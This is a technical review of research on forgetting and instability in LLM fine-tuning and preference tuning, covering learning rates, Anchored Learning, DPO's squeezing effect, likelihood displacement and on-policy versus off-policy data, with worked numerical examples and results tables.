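*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports larger losses than Diao and colleagues measured, with an average drop of 33.2 percentage points in general abilities. In one of its examples, SFT raised a model's accuracy in mathematics from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model stopped following formatting instructions.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, saw an almost total collapse. They attribute it to drift and try to limit how far the model's predictions move at each stage. Their method, Anchored Learning, works as follows:

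1. Finetune a copy of the model with ordinary SFT and freeze it.
2. Return to the original model and mix its predictions on the training data with those of the frozen copy, half and half.
3. Train the model towards this mixture.
4. Make a new mixture from the updated model and the frozen copy, and repeat, for five rounds in all.

If the mixture averages probabilities, its KL divergence from the current model is at most half the frozen copy's. The researchers mostly average the scores instead and prove a similar bound for that case.

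They tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on iGSM (synthetic school mathematics), MedCalc (medical calculations) and IFEval (instruction following). The general scores below are averages calculated from the individual results of six other tests of knowledge, programming and arithmetic.

| Method | iGSM | General after iGSM | MedCalc | General after MedCalc | IFEval | General after IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
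| Before finetuning | 18.4% | 57% | 13.3% | 57% | 39.8% | 57% |
| SFT, learning rate 10⁻⁵ | 100% | 2% | 57.4% | 3% | 69.4% | 52% |
| SFT, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 93.0% | 50% | 54.4% | 48% | 44.9% | 55% |
| SFT with a KL penalty | 60.6% | 12% | 35.6% | 9% | 50.4% | 52% |
| DFT | 52.4% | 32% | 14.5% | 44% | 57.5% | 55% |
| Masking high-perplexity tokens | 59.4% | 51% | 14.7% | 47% | 58.5% | 53% |
| Anchored Learning | 93.6% | 53% | 56.3% | 51% | 65.2% | 54% |

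The model that answered every iGSM question correctly could do almost nothing else, so its training was severely unstable in the sense of lost abilities. Part of this apparent loss may be a change in how the model answers rather than a loss of skill, as Chen and colleagues found for trivia questions after medical finetuning.

The MedCalc results also show a drawback of avoiding unlikely tokens. DFT and masking preserved most of the model's general ability, but it learned almost nothing about medical calculation, apparently because the unlikely tokens contained what it needed to learn.

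The KL penalty worked poorly here, and it helped only one of three models in Diao and colleagues' experiments. Kaplan and colleagues had much more success using a KL penalty when teaching new facts, perhaps because their reference model had already learned the question format.

Anchored Learning gave the best overall compromise on iGSM and MedCalc, but its theory doesn't fully explain why, because it bounds the size of each step and not the total distance. If each round reached its mixture exactly, five rounds would take the model 97% of the way to the frozen SFT copy, which presumably had lost most of its general abilities. Two models can also agree closely on iGSM questions and still behave differently on a programming test, so the gradual route or the softer targets may protect the other abilities. The method takes one and a half to two times as long as ordinary SFT.

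### Learning rate and length of training

A lower learning rate provides much of the benefit of these methods. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, report that it greatly reduces the loss of general abilities while performance on the target task stays comparable. They add a token-weighting method, TALR, for further improvement, but in tests by Diao and colleagues, every model trained with TALR lost about 5 points of general ability, much as with SFT. The effect of the learning rate was already known from machine translation. In *Robust Domain Adaptation for Pre-trained Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models* (2022), a higher rate improved the translation of medical texts from English to French, but the models forgot other language pairs.

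In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, cutting the learning rate tenfold raised the general score after finetuning on iGSM from 2% to 50%, but lowered the score on iGSM itself by 7 points. Even at the lower rate, the model's score on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, still fell from 22.5% to 0.4%. When asked to make 78 from 55, 56 and 77, the model defined variables in the style of the iGSM data and answered (55 + 56) × 77. On IFEval, the lower rate mostly prevented learning, and the score rose by 5 points, compared with 30 at the higher rate.

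A low learning rate can be the wrong choice. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained base models on 20,480 long mathematical solutions written by Qwen3-32B. After one epoch, the models were better at mathematics but worse at following instructions, and transfer to other tasks was even weaker with a smaller learning rate. Over eight epochs, most scores dipped and then recovered. Qwen3-14B-Base rose from 64.2% to 68.9% on IFEval, though InternLM2.5-20B finished about four points below its starting score.

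Ren and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, five times the rate at which Wang and colleagues' models collapsed, so the rate alone doesn't determine the damage. With the same settings, training on solutions from NuminaMath lowered Qwen3-14B-Base's IFEval score to 52.8%, which Ren and colleagues attribute to those solutions' poorer quality. They saw broad damage from the long solutions only when they doubled the rate, held it constant and trained for 16 epochs. The exception was safety, as even the successful runs made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

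Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, are more pessimistic about long training. They break a model's prediction down into the contributions of word combinations in the prompt. Early in LoRA finetuning, the model mainly drops unreliable combinations. Later it picks up new unreliable ones, and the gap between training loss and test loss widens. They place this shift within roughly the first 1,000 updates. This may not contradict the findings by Ren and colleagues, whose eight-epoch runs had only 640 updates, though on much longer responses.

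Data far from pretraining can cause harm indirectly, by requiring more training. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, models without specialist text in their pretraining mix started finetuning with a higher loss and needed more aggressive optimisation to catch up, which raised their loss on general text. This is better evidence for a link between distant data and drift than the size of the gradient on any single token, but it doesn't show whether training was unstable.

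### Random seeds and loss spikes

Finetuning BERT, a language model from 2018, on small datasets was well known to be unstable. Some runs failed outright while others that differed only in random seed did well. Later work traced this largely to optimisation settings, such as a missing correction in the optimiser and too few updates. The problem doesn't seem to affect every kind of finetuning today. Ren and colleagues repeated their training on long solutions with different seeds and got fairly similar results.

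There is little direct evidence that distant data make the loss spike or diverge. In one clear case of divergence, reported in *GAIN* (2026), full finetuning of Mistral-7B on about 200,000 tokens raised perplexity by 62% on the finetuning domain and by 220% on other text. *GAIN* attributes this to the dataset being far too small for a model of that size, not to its content being unfamiliar. GPT-2, a much smaller model, adapted to its domain without diverging, although its perplexity on general text rose by 16%.

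Diao and colleagues tracked the loss on tokens where the model had low entropy, which include the confident conflicts. If conflict with the model's predictions caused spikes, they should have appeared in this loss, but ordinary SFT drove it towards zero.

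## Preference tuning on responses the model finds unlikely

SFT only raises the probability of its target responses, while preference tuning also lowers the probability of rejected ones. This can cause kinds of harm that SFT does not, especially when the model was already very unlikely to write the rejected response. Several research groups have found that during direct preference optimisation (DPO), the preferred response often becomes less likely along with the rejected one.

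### The DPO loss

DPO keeps a fixed reference model, usually the result of SFT, and trains a copy of it. For each pair of responses, the training program computes how far the copy has moved from the reference:

change(response) = ln p(response) − ln p_ref(response)

The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes:

margin = β × [change(preferred) − change(rejected)]

loss = −ln σ(margin), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

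The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, such as 0.1, controls how closely the model stays to the reference. At the start of training the two models are identical, so the margin is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

The gradient of this loss is

−β × [1 − σ(margin)] × [gradient of ln p(preferred) − gradient of ln p(rejected)]

Each update therefore combines an SFT step on the preferred response with a reversed SFT step on the rejected one, both with the same weight. The weight shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs that the model already separates well have less influence.

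The loss can fall while both responses become less likely. Suppose the preferred response drops to half its original probability and the rejected one to a hundredth. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.39 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.52. Multiplying both probabilities by the same factor does not change the loss. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves this for whole datasets.

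Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) give an extreme example in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*. The reference model assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two responses, and the data consist of one comparison between them. One model that minimises the DPO loss assigns 0.1 to the preferred response, 0 to the rejected one, and 0.9 to a third response that has zero probability under the reference model. The example shows that the loss allows this outcome, but it doesn't show that training would produce it.

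### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trace the missing probability to the reversed SFT step. For a single token, this step changes the model's scores as follows:

new score = old score + η × (p − e)

Here η is the step size, p − e is the gradient of the SFT loss, and e now marks the rejected token. The step lowers the rejected token's score and raises each other token's score in proportion to its current probability.

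Take four tokens with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and a step of size 1 against the last:

1. The scores change by +0.70, +0.20, +0.09 and −0.99.
2. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its change gives 1.410, 0.244, 0.098 and 0.004.
3. Dividing by the total, 1.756, gives the new probabilities: 0.803, 0.139, 0.056 and 0.002.

The most likely token gains 0.10 in probability, but the rejected token started with only 0.01, so nearly all of the gain comes from the second and third tokens, which the step did not target. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that, in this simple setting, the rejected token always loses probability and the most likely of the other tokens always gains. If all tokens start out equally likely, every token except the rejected one gains equally, but if one token dominates, as it often does in a language model's predictions,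 all the rest tend to lose probability.

The next table compares the same step against three different tokens.

| Rejected token | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| Fourth | 0.803 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.002 |
| Second | 0.877 | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.006 |
| First | 0.595 | 0.280 | 0.113 | 0.012 |

Rejecting the most likely token frees about 0.10 of probability, enough for every other token to gain. Rejecting the fourth most likely token frees less than 0.01, so the most likely token can gain only by taking probability from the others. The third most likely token loses more when the fourth is rejected than when the second is. The most likely token gains most when the second is rejected, because it takes most of the probability that the second loses.

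An unlikely rejected token also disrupts training for longer than an unlikely SFT target. The SFT gradient shrinks as the model learns its target, but the gradient against a rejected token doesn't shrink as that token's probability approaches 0. In the example, its length grows from 1.23 to 1.29 after one step. Only the weight 1 − σ(margin) can eventually stop these updates.

Off-policy rejected responses are often unlikely under the model, so Ren and Sutherland expect them to cause more squeezing.

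They looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, tracking the likelihood of many possible responses to the training prompts. During DPO, every kind of response they tracked became less likely, including the preferred one and random strings of words. Rewordings of the preferred response fell faster than the preferred response, so the upward push on it was evidently working but was too weak to offset the general decline.

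To find where the probability had gone, the researchers summed the log-probabilities of the model's top choice at each position in the preferred response. Over eight epochs this total rose from −113 to −63. The top choices don't necessarily form a sensible text, because the model predicts each one from the preferred response up to that point, not from its earlier top choices. Some of the trained models also got stuck in loops, repeatedly thanking the user.

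The rising total confirms that the predictions became sharper, though something other than squeezing could have caused this. The decline was also faster after a longer SFT stage, which is more specific evidence for squeezing. Longer SFT makes the predictions more peaked and the rejected responses less likely, and both changes should strengthen squeezing.

### Training on both responses first

If the harm comes from rejecting unlikely responses, making those responses more likely beforehand should reduce it. Ren and Sutherland tested this by adding the rejected responses to the SFT data, then running DPO as usual. The table gives the resulting model's win rate against a model whose SFT data had only the preferred responses.

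| Epochs of DPO | Judged by ChatGPT | Judged by Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Before DPO the model was slightly worse, which is unsurprising after training on inferior answers. After DPO it was better, although the two judges disagreed about how much. As predicted, the probabilities of other responses fell more slowly, and the total probability of the top choices dropped when DPO began.

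This experiment is better evidence than the tracking alone because the researchers changed the suspected cause. But the extra responses also doubled the SFT data, so some of the improvement may come from additional training. Repetitive answers became less common but did not disappear.

The remedy is risky if the rejected responses are harmful, since SFT teaches the model to write them and DPO may not fully undo this. Ren suggests training on a varied set of acceptable answers instead, so that the rejected response no longer has a very low probability.

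### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement as a drop in the average log-probability of the preferred responses even as training lowers the loss. They call it benign if the probability moves to equally good responses, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

The researchers reduced the problem to a single prompt that asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. After one epoch of SFT on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

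| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Some of the answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 → 0.27 | "Yes" with a space before it |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" in lower case |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

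When the model was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the displaced probability went to other ways of writing "yes", which is harmless. When the two answers had similar meanings, some of it went to the opposite answer. The preferred answers were all likely before DPO began, so displacement doesn't require a preferred response that is unlikely under the model. Displacement also occurred without the SFT stage.

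The explanation lies in how the model computes its scores. The network condenses the prompt into a hidden vector **h**, and each token has a vector **W** of its own. A token's score is the product **W** · **h**. If the token vectors stay fixed, a DPO step moves **h** in the direction

**W**(preferred) − **W**(rejected)

In this invented example, each word is a vector whose first coordinate stands for agreement and whose second stands for mildness. "Yes" is (1, 0.5), "No" is (−1, 0.5) and "Never", a stronger "no", is (−2, 0). The step from "Never" to "No" is (1, 0.5), which is also the vector for "Yes". Taking that step has the following effect.

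| Answer | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | −0.75 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Never (rejected) | −2.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Yes | +1.25 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

The step has the intended effect, making "No" 59 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times. But the disagreement that "No" and "Never" both express cancels out of the difference between them. In a real model the token vectors also change, which helps the preferred answer.

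For longer responses, the hidden vectors matter too. Razin and colleagues add up the hidden vectors at every position of each response and compute what they call the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = **S**(preferred) · **S**(rejected) − **S**(preferred) · **S**(preferred)

where **S** is the sum for one response. A high score means that the two responses are similar inside the model, so pushing one down tends to drag the other down.

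The researchers tested the score by training models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The higher a group's CHES score, the more probability its preferred responses lost, while in groups with low scores the preferred responses became more likely. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor the similarity of their last hidden vectors alone predicted displacement. CHES partly measures length, because high-scoring pairs often had a rejected response longer than the preferred one.

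### When training to refuse makes refusals rarer

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two instruction-tuned models refuse more unsafe requests. They sampled two responses to each request from the model itself and marked refusals as preferred. If both or neither of the responses were refusals, they used a reward model to choose the preferred one.

The only aim of the DPO training was to make the models refuse unsafe requests, but they refused fewer of them afterwards. On the training requests, the refusal rate dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It dropped by similar amounts on held-out requests.

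For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, which resembles the case of "No" and "Never". Making one refusal less likely made refusals in general less likely. Training separately on pairs without refusals did similar damage.

To fix this, they filtered the data, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Most of these pairs had one refusal and one compliant answer, and training on them raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but keeping more made refusals rarer again. Adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards the preferred response, also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

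Distance from the model can't explain these results, because the harmful pairs were on-policy. When the models were trained on off-policy responses, which other models had written and people had labelled, the preferred responses became more likely and the models did not become less safe. A clear contrast between the two responses seems to have mattered more than their source.

### Why squeezing is not the whole cause

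Razin and colleagues also object to squeezing as a general explanation of displacement. Ren and Sutherland's calculation covers the push against the rejected token alone, whereas DPO pairs it with a push towards the preferred one. If both tokens follow the same text, the terms that cause squeezing cancel:

−(p − e_preferred) + (p − e_rejected) = e_preferred − e_rejected

A paired step changes the scores of only the two tokens in the pair. In the four-token example, if the third token is preferred to the fourth, the step gives probabilities of 0.61, 0.17, 0.21 and 0.003. The third token's probability more than doubles, and the first token stays 3.5 times as likely as the second. Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred answer can never lose probability in this setting, where the hidden vector is fixed. The displacement in their one-token experiments must therefore come from changes in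 the hidden vector.

Ren and Sutherland accept that the two pushes cancel when the preceding text is identical, but Ren replies in his later thesis that it rarely stays identical for long. If one response begins "I think" and the other "I don't believe", the model predicts "think" and "don't" from the same context, but the contexts differ for every later token. Each push then acts on a different prediction, and squeezing can build up over a long response.

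Ren tested this with a toy model that predicts each of 16 tokens from the one before. Training it on random sequences alone flattened its predictions. When the training also lowered the probability of an equal number of random sequences of the same length, the predictions became sharper. The model's hidden vectors were fixed, so the mechanism that Razin and colleagues describe could not have caused the sharpening.

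Ren also argues that the thousands of rejected responses to other prompts lower a preferred response's probability more than its own rejected partner does. Each has a tiny effect, but they all push probability towards the model's top choices. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that a single update on one pair made the preferred response and another with a similar meaning more likely, while a single update on a whole batch made many of the preferred responses less likely. They attribute this partly to similarities in meaning between responses, which would fit either account.

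Both mechanisms can probably operate in the same run. The one-token experiments show that similar representations are enough on their own. Squeezing plausibly also contributes when responses are long and the rejected ones are unlikely, but no experiment has varied the probability of the rejected response while holding its similarity to the preferred one constant.

### Moving the reference model closer to the data

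Xu and colleagues ran an early test of how the distance between a model and its preference data affects training. They compared DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, on a set of programming problems called APPS. They started each method from the pretrained Code Llama 13B and from a version that SFT had brought closer to the preference data. The score is the share of problems that at least one of five attempts solved.

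| Starting and reference model | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.24% | 13.8% |
| After SFT | 12.8% | 15.1% |

SFT trains the model on the task as well as changing the distance. But PPO gained only 1.3 points from the better starting point, while DPO gained 12.6, so the task knowledge from SFT can't easily account for the whole difference.

Without DPO, the pretrained model scored about 8.5% with a few solved examples in the prompt, and about 12.7% after SFT. These are averages over the three difficulty levels, weighted by size. Compared with these scores, DPO removed nearly all of the model's ability when training began from the distant starting point and added almost nothing from the closer one.

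Starting with a model closer to the preference data does not always prevent a collapse. On CodeContest, a harder set of problems, Code Llama 34B solved 15.2% of the test problems after SFT. After one epoch of DPO, it solved none and wrote many meaningless snippets. Each preference pair contained a correct and an incorrect program from the dataset. Squeezing could explain the meaningless output, but so could the pairs themselves, since correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem can be very similar. Xu and colleagues did not track the probabilities that would distinguish the two explanations. Displacement is also unlikely to be benign in programming, because few possible programs are correct.

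A second test used SafeRLHF, a dataset of responses labelled for safety and helpfulness. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B with SFT on Alpaca, the general instruction set, and then applied DPO. The resulting model gave safe responses 55.4% of the time. This rose to 71.8% when they also trained the model on safe responses from SafeRLHF before DPO. With PPO, the rate was at least 99.5% from both starting points.

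Removing pairs with two unsafe responses raised DPO's safety rate from 71.8% to 80.8%, and also removing pairs with two safe responses raised it to 95.8%. This improved safety more than moving the reference model did. The result fits the finding by Razin and colleagues that pairs of the same type are the most harmful, although Xu and colleagues attribute it to noise and controversy in the labels. The last step also reduced helpfulness to below its level before any filtering.

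### Whether the gradient vanishes on unlikely preferred responses

According to a 2026 argument, DPO's gradient vanishes when the preferred response is strictly off-policy, because the model gives that response almost no probability. If so, training on such responses would neither help nor harm the model.

The formula for the gradient contradicts this at the start of training. The weight on a pair depends on how the model's probabilities compare with the reference model's, not on how large they are. If a response has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ under both models, the ratio is 1 and the change is 0, so the weight is β/2, the same as for a response the model would often write. The rest of the gradient is the ordinary SFT gradient, which is large for unlikely tokens.

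The argument is partly right about the model's behaviour. Even if training made that response a million times as likely, the model would still practically never write it. The model can also nearly stop learning from a pair later in training, before the preferred response has become any more likely, just because the rejected response has become less likely. With β at 0.1, a fall of 46 in the rejected response's log-probability is enough to cut the weight on the pair's gradient to a fiftieth of its starting value. Over 100 tokens, that is an average fall of 0.46 per token, or about 37% in each token's probability.

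The same starting weight applies to an unlikely rejected response. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses to which the model already assigns low probability. It finds that DPO's weighting often fails to suppress the gradient from them. On this view, squeezing results from leaving that gradient unregulated and is not an inherent flaw of preference tuning.

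In *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue instead that DPO trains too much on the rejected response in general. They take the derivative of the loss with respect to each response's probability. If the preferred response has probability 0.09 and the rejected one 0.01, the derivative is nine times as large for the rejected one.

But the factor of nine doesn't mean that the rejected response has nine times the effect on the model, because training does not adjust probabilities directly. The two responses have equal weight in terms of log-probabilities, and the formula Ma and colleagues give for a single update changes the two scores by equal and opposite amounts. Ma and colleagues' theory also assumes that the scores of different responses move almost independently, which excludes the effects of similarity that Razin and colleagues measured.

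### Which mechanisms can occur in SFT

Squeezing occurs only when training explicitly pushes down a particular token's probability, so it cannot occur in SFT. In the earlier example, an SFT step towards the fourth token changes the probabilities from 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01 to 0.56, 0.26, 0.13 and 0.04. The most likely token loses probability, and the second and third tokens gain some even though neither is the target. Training on an unlikely target therefore flattens the prediction at first. Many epochs of SFT can still make a model overconfident, as in over-memorisation, but the probability then concentrates on the training target rather than on the token the model previously found most likely.

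Likelihood displacement, as Razin and colleagues define it, also cannot happen in SFT, because the SFT loss falls only when the targets become more likely on average. Individual targets can still become less likely when updates on other examples interfere with them.

Similar representations can interfere with each other in both SFT and DPO. In SFT, two similar responses to the same prompt tend to become more likely together, which is mostly harmless. The similarity does damage when similar prompts need different answers, as when learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes the model place Milan there. In DPO, it can also do damage within a single preference pair, because training pushes two similar responses in opposite directions.

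Ren points out that methods other than DPO also lower the probability of selected text, including machine unlearning, which tries to make a model forget something, and reinforcement learning that penalises poor responses. He describes cases in reinforcement learning where correct responses barely gain probability, or even lose it, because they share tokens or context with penalised incorrect ones.

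DPO's failures on distant data are therefore poor evidence of how SFT behaves on such data. On APPS, DPO ruined the pretrained Code Llama 13B, while SFT improved it.

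## Whether training data closer to the model does less harm

If data harm a model because they are far from what it would write, closer data with the same content and quality should do less harm. Researchers usually test this by comparing on-policy responses, which the model writes itself, with off-policy ones. But the two tend to differ in other ways too. A stronger model's responses are usually better, and a model's own correct solutions come mostly from problems it can already solve, so it has less to learn from them. Style and length also vary with the source. A method may also cause less forgetting simply because it changes the model less.

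### Fresh and stale preference pairs

Much of the work on preference tuning starts from a 2024 result by Tajwar and colleagues. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) summarises the result as showing that on-policy responses, even suboptimal ones, are preferable to off-policy responses.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, compared on-policy and off-policy DPO on a summarisation task, starting both from Pythia-1.4B after SFT. In the on-policy version, the current model wrote two new summaries of every text in each of five rounds, and a reward model picked the better one. The off-policy version trained for five epochs on the pairs from the first round. The on-policy model kept improving, while the off-policy model levelled off early and got worse after the first epoch.

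The model had also written the "off-policy" summaries, just before training began, so this experiment compares fresh data with stale data. The on-policy model also saw five times as many different summaries. Training on the same pairs five times could have caused the decline even if the data's distance from the model had no effect.

The researchers repeated the comparison on general chat with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The win rate in the table comes from AlpacaEval 2 and corrects for judges' preference for long answers. The other columns are benchmark scores.

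| Model | Win rate | MMLU | GSM8K | ARC | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 32.0% | 66.8 | 75.9 | 62.5 | 52.5 |
| Off-policy DPO, three epochs | 41.3% | 67.1 | 76.5 | 65.6 | 57.2 |
| On-policy DPO, three rounds | 45.4% | 67.1 | 77.3 | 64.5 | 55.5 |

Fresh pairs taught the model more, but the stale ones did no measurable harm. The model improved on every benchmark with both.

Kim and colleagues explain the advantage of fresh pairs by coverage, meaning how well the sampled responses cover those that an ideally trained model would give. In their simplified linear model, reaching an error of ε takes a number of samples proportional to

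C / ε² with pairs from the starting model, and C × ln(1/ε) with fresh pairs

where C grows as coverage gets worse. For an error of 0.01, these come to 10,000 C and 4.6 C, ignoring constants. The distance that matters here is between the data and the *ideal* model, not between the data and the current one. Responses from a better model could therefore be more useful than the model's own. Kim and colleagues even design a fixed set of samples, chosen before training, that needs only two rounds.

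### Swapping the model that writes the responses

Zhang and colleagues finetuned EuroLLM-9B on prompts in seven European languages, using either its own responses or those of aya-3B, a smaller model. Each model wrote 64 responses per prompt, and a reward model scored them. For SFT, the researchers kept only the highest-scoring response. For DPO, they paired it with one whose score was about two standard deviations below the average.

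The next table gives the change in benchmark scores after training on all the languages together, averaged over the seven languages.

| Training | EuroLLM-9B's own responses | aya-3B's responses |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the best response | 0.0 | −6.8 |
| DPO on pairs | +0.4 | +0.2 |

The source of the responses made a large difference to SFT and almost none to DPO. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gains from DPO require on-policy data, but an average difference of 0.2 points is weak support for this. Their SFT results are more striking because both sources used the same prompts, selection procedure and training settings.

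However, aya-3B's best responses were probably worse than EuroLLM-9B's, since it scored lower in all seven languages before finetuning. The English results are weak evidence that this difference in quality matters. SFT on English alone lowered the English score by 2.5 points with aya-3B's responses, by 0.5 with the model's own, and by only 0.1 with the dataset's original responses, which are also off-policy. Distance from the model does not explain this pattern, although it comes from a single language.

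DPO's apparent safety is also hard to interpret, because SFT used a learning rate 40 times as high. Fresh data did not help in a test on Danish. DPO on a fixed set of the model's own responses raised the score by about 0.6 points, while DPO with new responses throughout training stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score. The version with new responses drew only 16 per prompt.

### When better responses matter more

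Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied quality directly. They collected five responses to each prompt from existing datasets and Mistral models, and ranked them with a reward model. They then ran DPO on Llama 3.1 8B after SFT, with different ranks as the preferred and rejected responses. On prompts from UltraFeedback, the win rate was 12.7% before DPO and changed as follows:

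| Preferred response | Rejected response | Win rate | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% | 64.8 | 77.4 |
| Best | Second best | 33.6% | 62.5 | 76.0 |
| Second worst | Worst | 25.8% | 61.4 | 76.5 |

Improving the preferred response raised the win rate by up to 10.7 points, while changing the rejected one made a difference of about 3 points. In a further test, widening the quality gap between the two responses while keeping the preferred ones the same added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

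Although most of these responses probably came from other models, training on the best ones improved every benchmark, including IFEval, where the score started at 74.3. With a smaller set of prompts from Open Assistant 2, the IFEval score fell to 72.3 when the best response was used as the preferred one, and to 66.5 when the second-worst response was used instead. Pan and colleagues did not measure how likely the model was to write each response, so the responses' quality and their distance from the model may have varied together.

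With good preferred responses, making 10% of the data on-policy (generated by the model itself) raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% but lowered the TruthfulQA score by about two points. With poor preferred responses, the win rate rose only from 25.8% to 27.7%. Raising the on-policy share to 20% brought no further gain in either case.

In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) compared four training methods, with 225 trained models for each. One of their datasets, Magpie-Air, contains responses from a stronger model than the ones they trained. The responses in the other, UltraFeedback, were worse than the starting models' own. Most methods did best with the original responses on Magpie-Air and with the model's own samples on UltraFeedback. For one of the models, a Llama 8B, ordinary SFT on the preferred responses raised the win rate from 18.1% to 23.0%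 on Magpie-Air but lowered it to 9.8% on UltraFeedback. Both sets of responses were off-policy, so that alone can't explain the fall.

The better source of responses also depended on the strength of the KL penalty. With a strong penalty, Matrenok and colleagues' method worked better on the model's own samples, if there were enough of them to estimate the rewards. A strong penalty keeps the model near its starting point, so it can make little use of responses it would rarely write. With a weak penalty, the stronger model's responses gave the best results overall. The researchers caution that the weak penalty suits narrow tasks and would be unstable in large training pipelines.

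The starting model matters too. In *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), DPO on a lightly finetuned Mistral 7B worked better with responses from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much stronger model, than with Mistral's own. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already been extensively finetuned, did better with their own responses. Wang and colleagues suggest that a lightly finetuned model is harmed less by responses from a different distribution. It may also have had more to gain from better answers.

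Their own method combines the two sources within a single response. The stronger model writes the first two to eight tokens and the model in training writes the rest. To check how natural the result is for the model, they compute a consistency weight:

weight = exp(average of ln [p(token) / Σ p(v)²])

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary and equals the average probability of a token that the model samples itself. In the Toledo example, the probabilities are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, so the sum is 0.375. The ratio is then 0.67 for "Punta" and 1.33 for "Belmopan". A model's own responses usually have a weight above 0.9, and other models' responses fall below 0.6.

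A short opening from the stronger model raised the reward score noticeably and reduced consistency only slightly, and DPO on these mixed responses did better than DPO on either source alone. But the mixed responses were sampled at a lower temperature than the purely on-policy ones, which could account for some of the gain. The first few tokens may also contain much of the useful information, because they often determine how the rest of the response goes.

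Most of this evidence concerns how much a model gains from preference tuning, and response quality often matters more to those gains than distance from the model. Preferred responses that lowered scores were usually poor. The choice of pairs can matter more than quality or distance. For example, Razin and colleagues made models refuse less often by training them on pairs that the models had written themselves.

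### KL divergence and reinforcement learning

Evidence that closer data prevent forgetting comes mainly from comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal relate forgetting to the KL divergence between the finetuned model and the starting one. They argue that, among the many models that can solve a new task, online reinforcement learning tends towards the one with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) summarise this argument in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* with the example of 2 + 2, to which "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all correct answers.

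Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model gives these three answers with probabilities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10, and is wrong the other half of the time. For any trained model that always answers correctly,

KL(trained‖base) = −ln P_base(correct) + KL(trained‖base when correct)

where "base when correct" is the base model's mix of correct answers, here 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. The first term is the unavoidable cost of being right, ln 2 or 0.69. The second is the cost of changing the wording. It is zero if the trained model keeps the base model's mix. If SFT teaches the model always to write "four", the second term is 1.61 and the total is 2.30, although the model is no more accurate.

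Reinforcement learning rewards all three answers equally, so the reward doesn't directly favour any of them, but in practice training still changes the mix somewhat. In the simplest version of the algorithm, each step raises a correct answer's score in proportion to its current probability, so the score of "4" rises three times as much as that of "four", and "4" becomes more dominant.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea on a small image-classification task in which several labels were equally correct. They trained two models with SFT on different mixes of correct labels. One model kept its earlier abilities better than the other, but both kept them less well than a model trained with reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the choice among equally correct answers can affect how much a model forgets.

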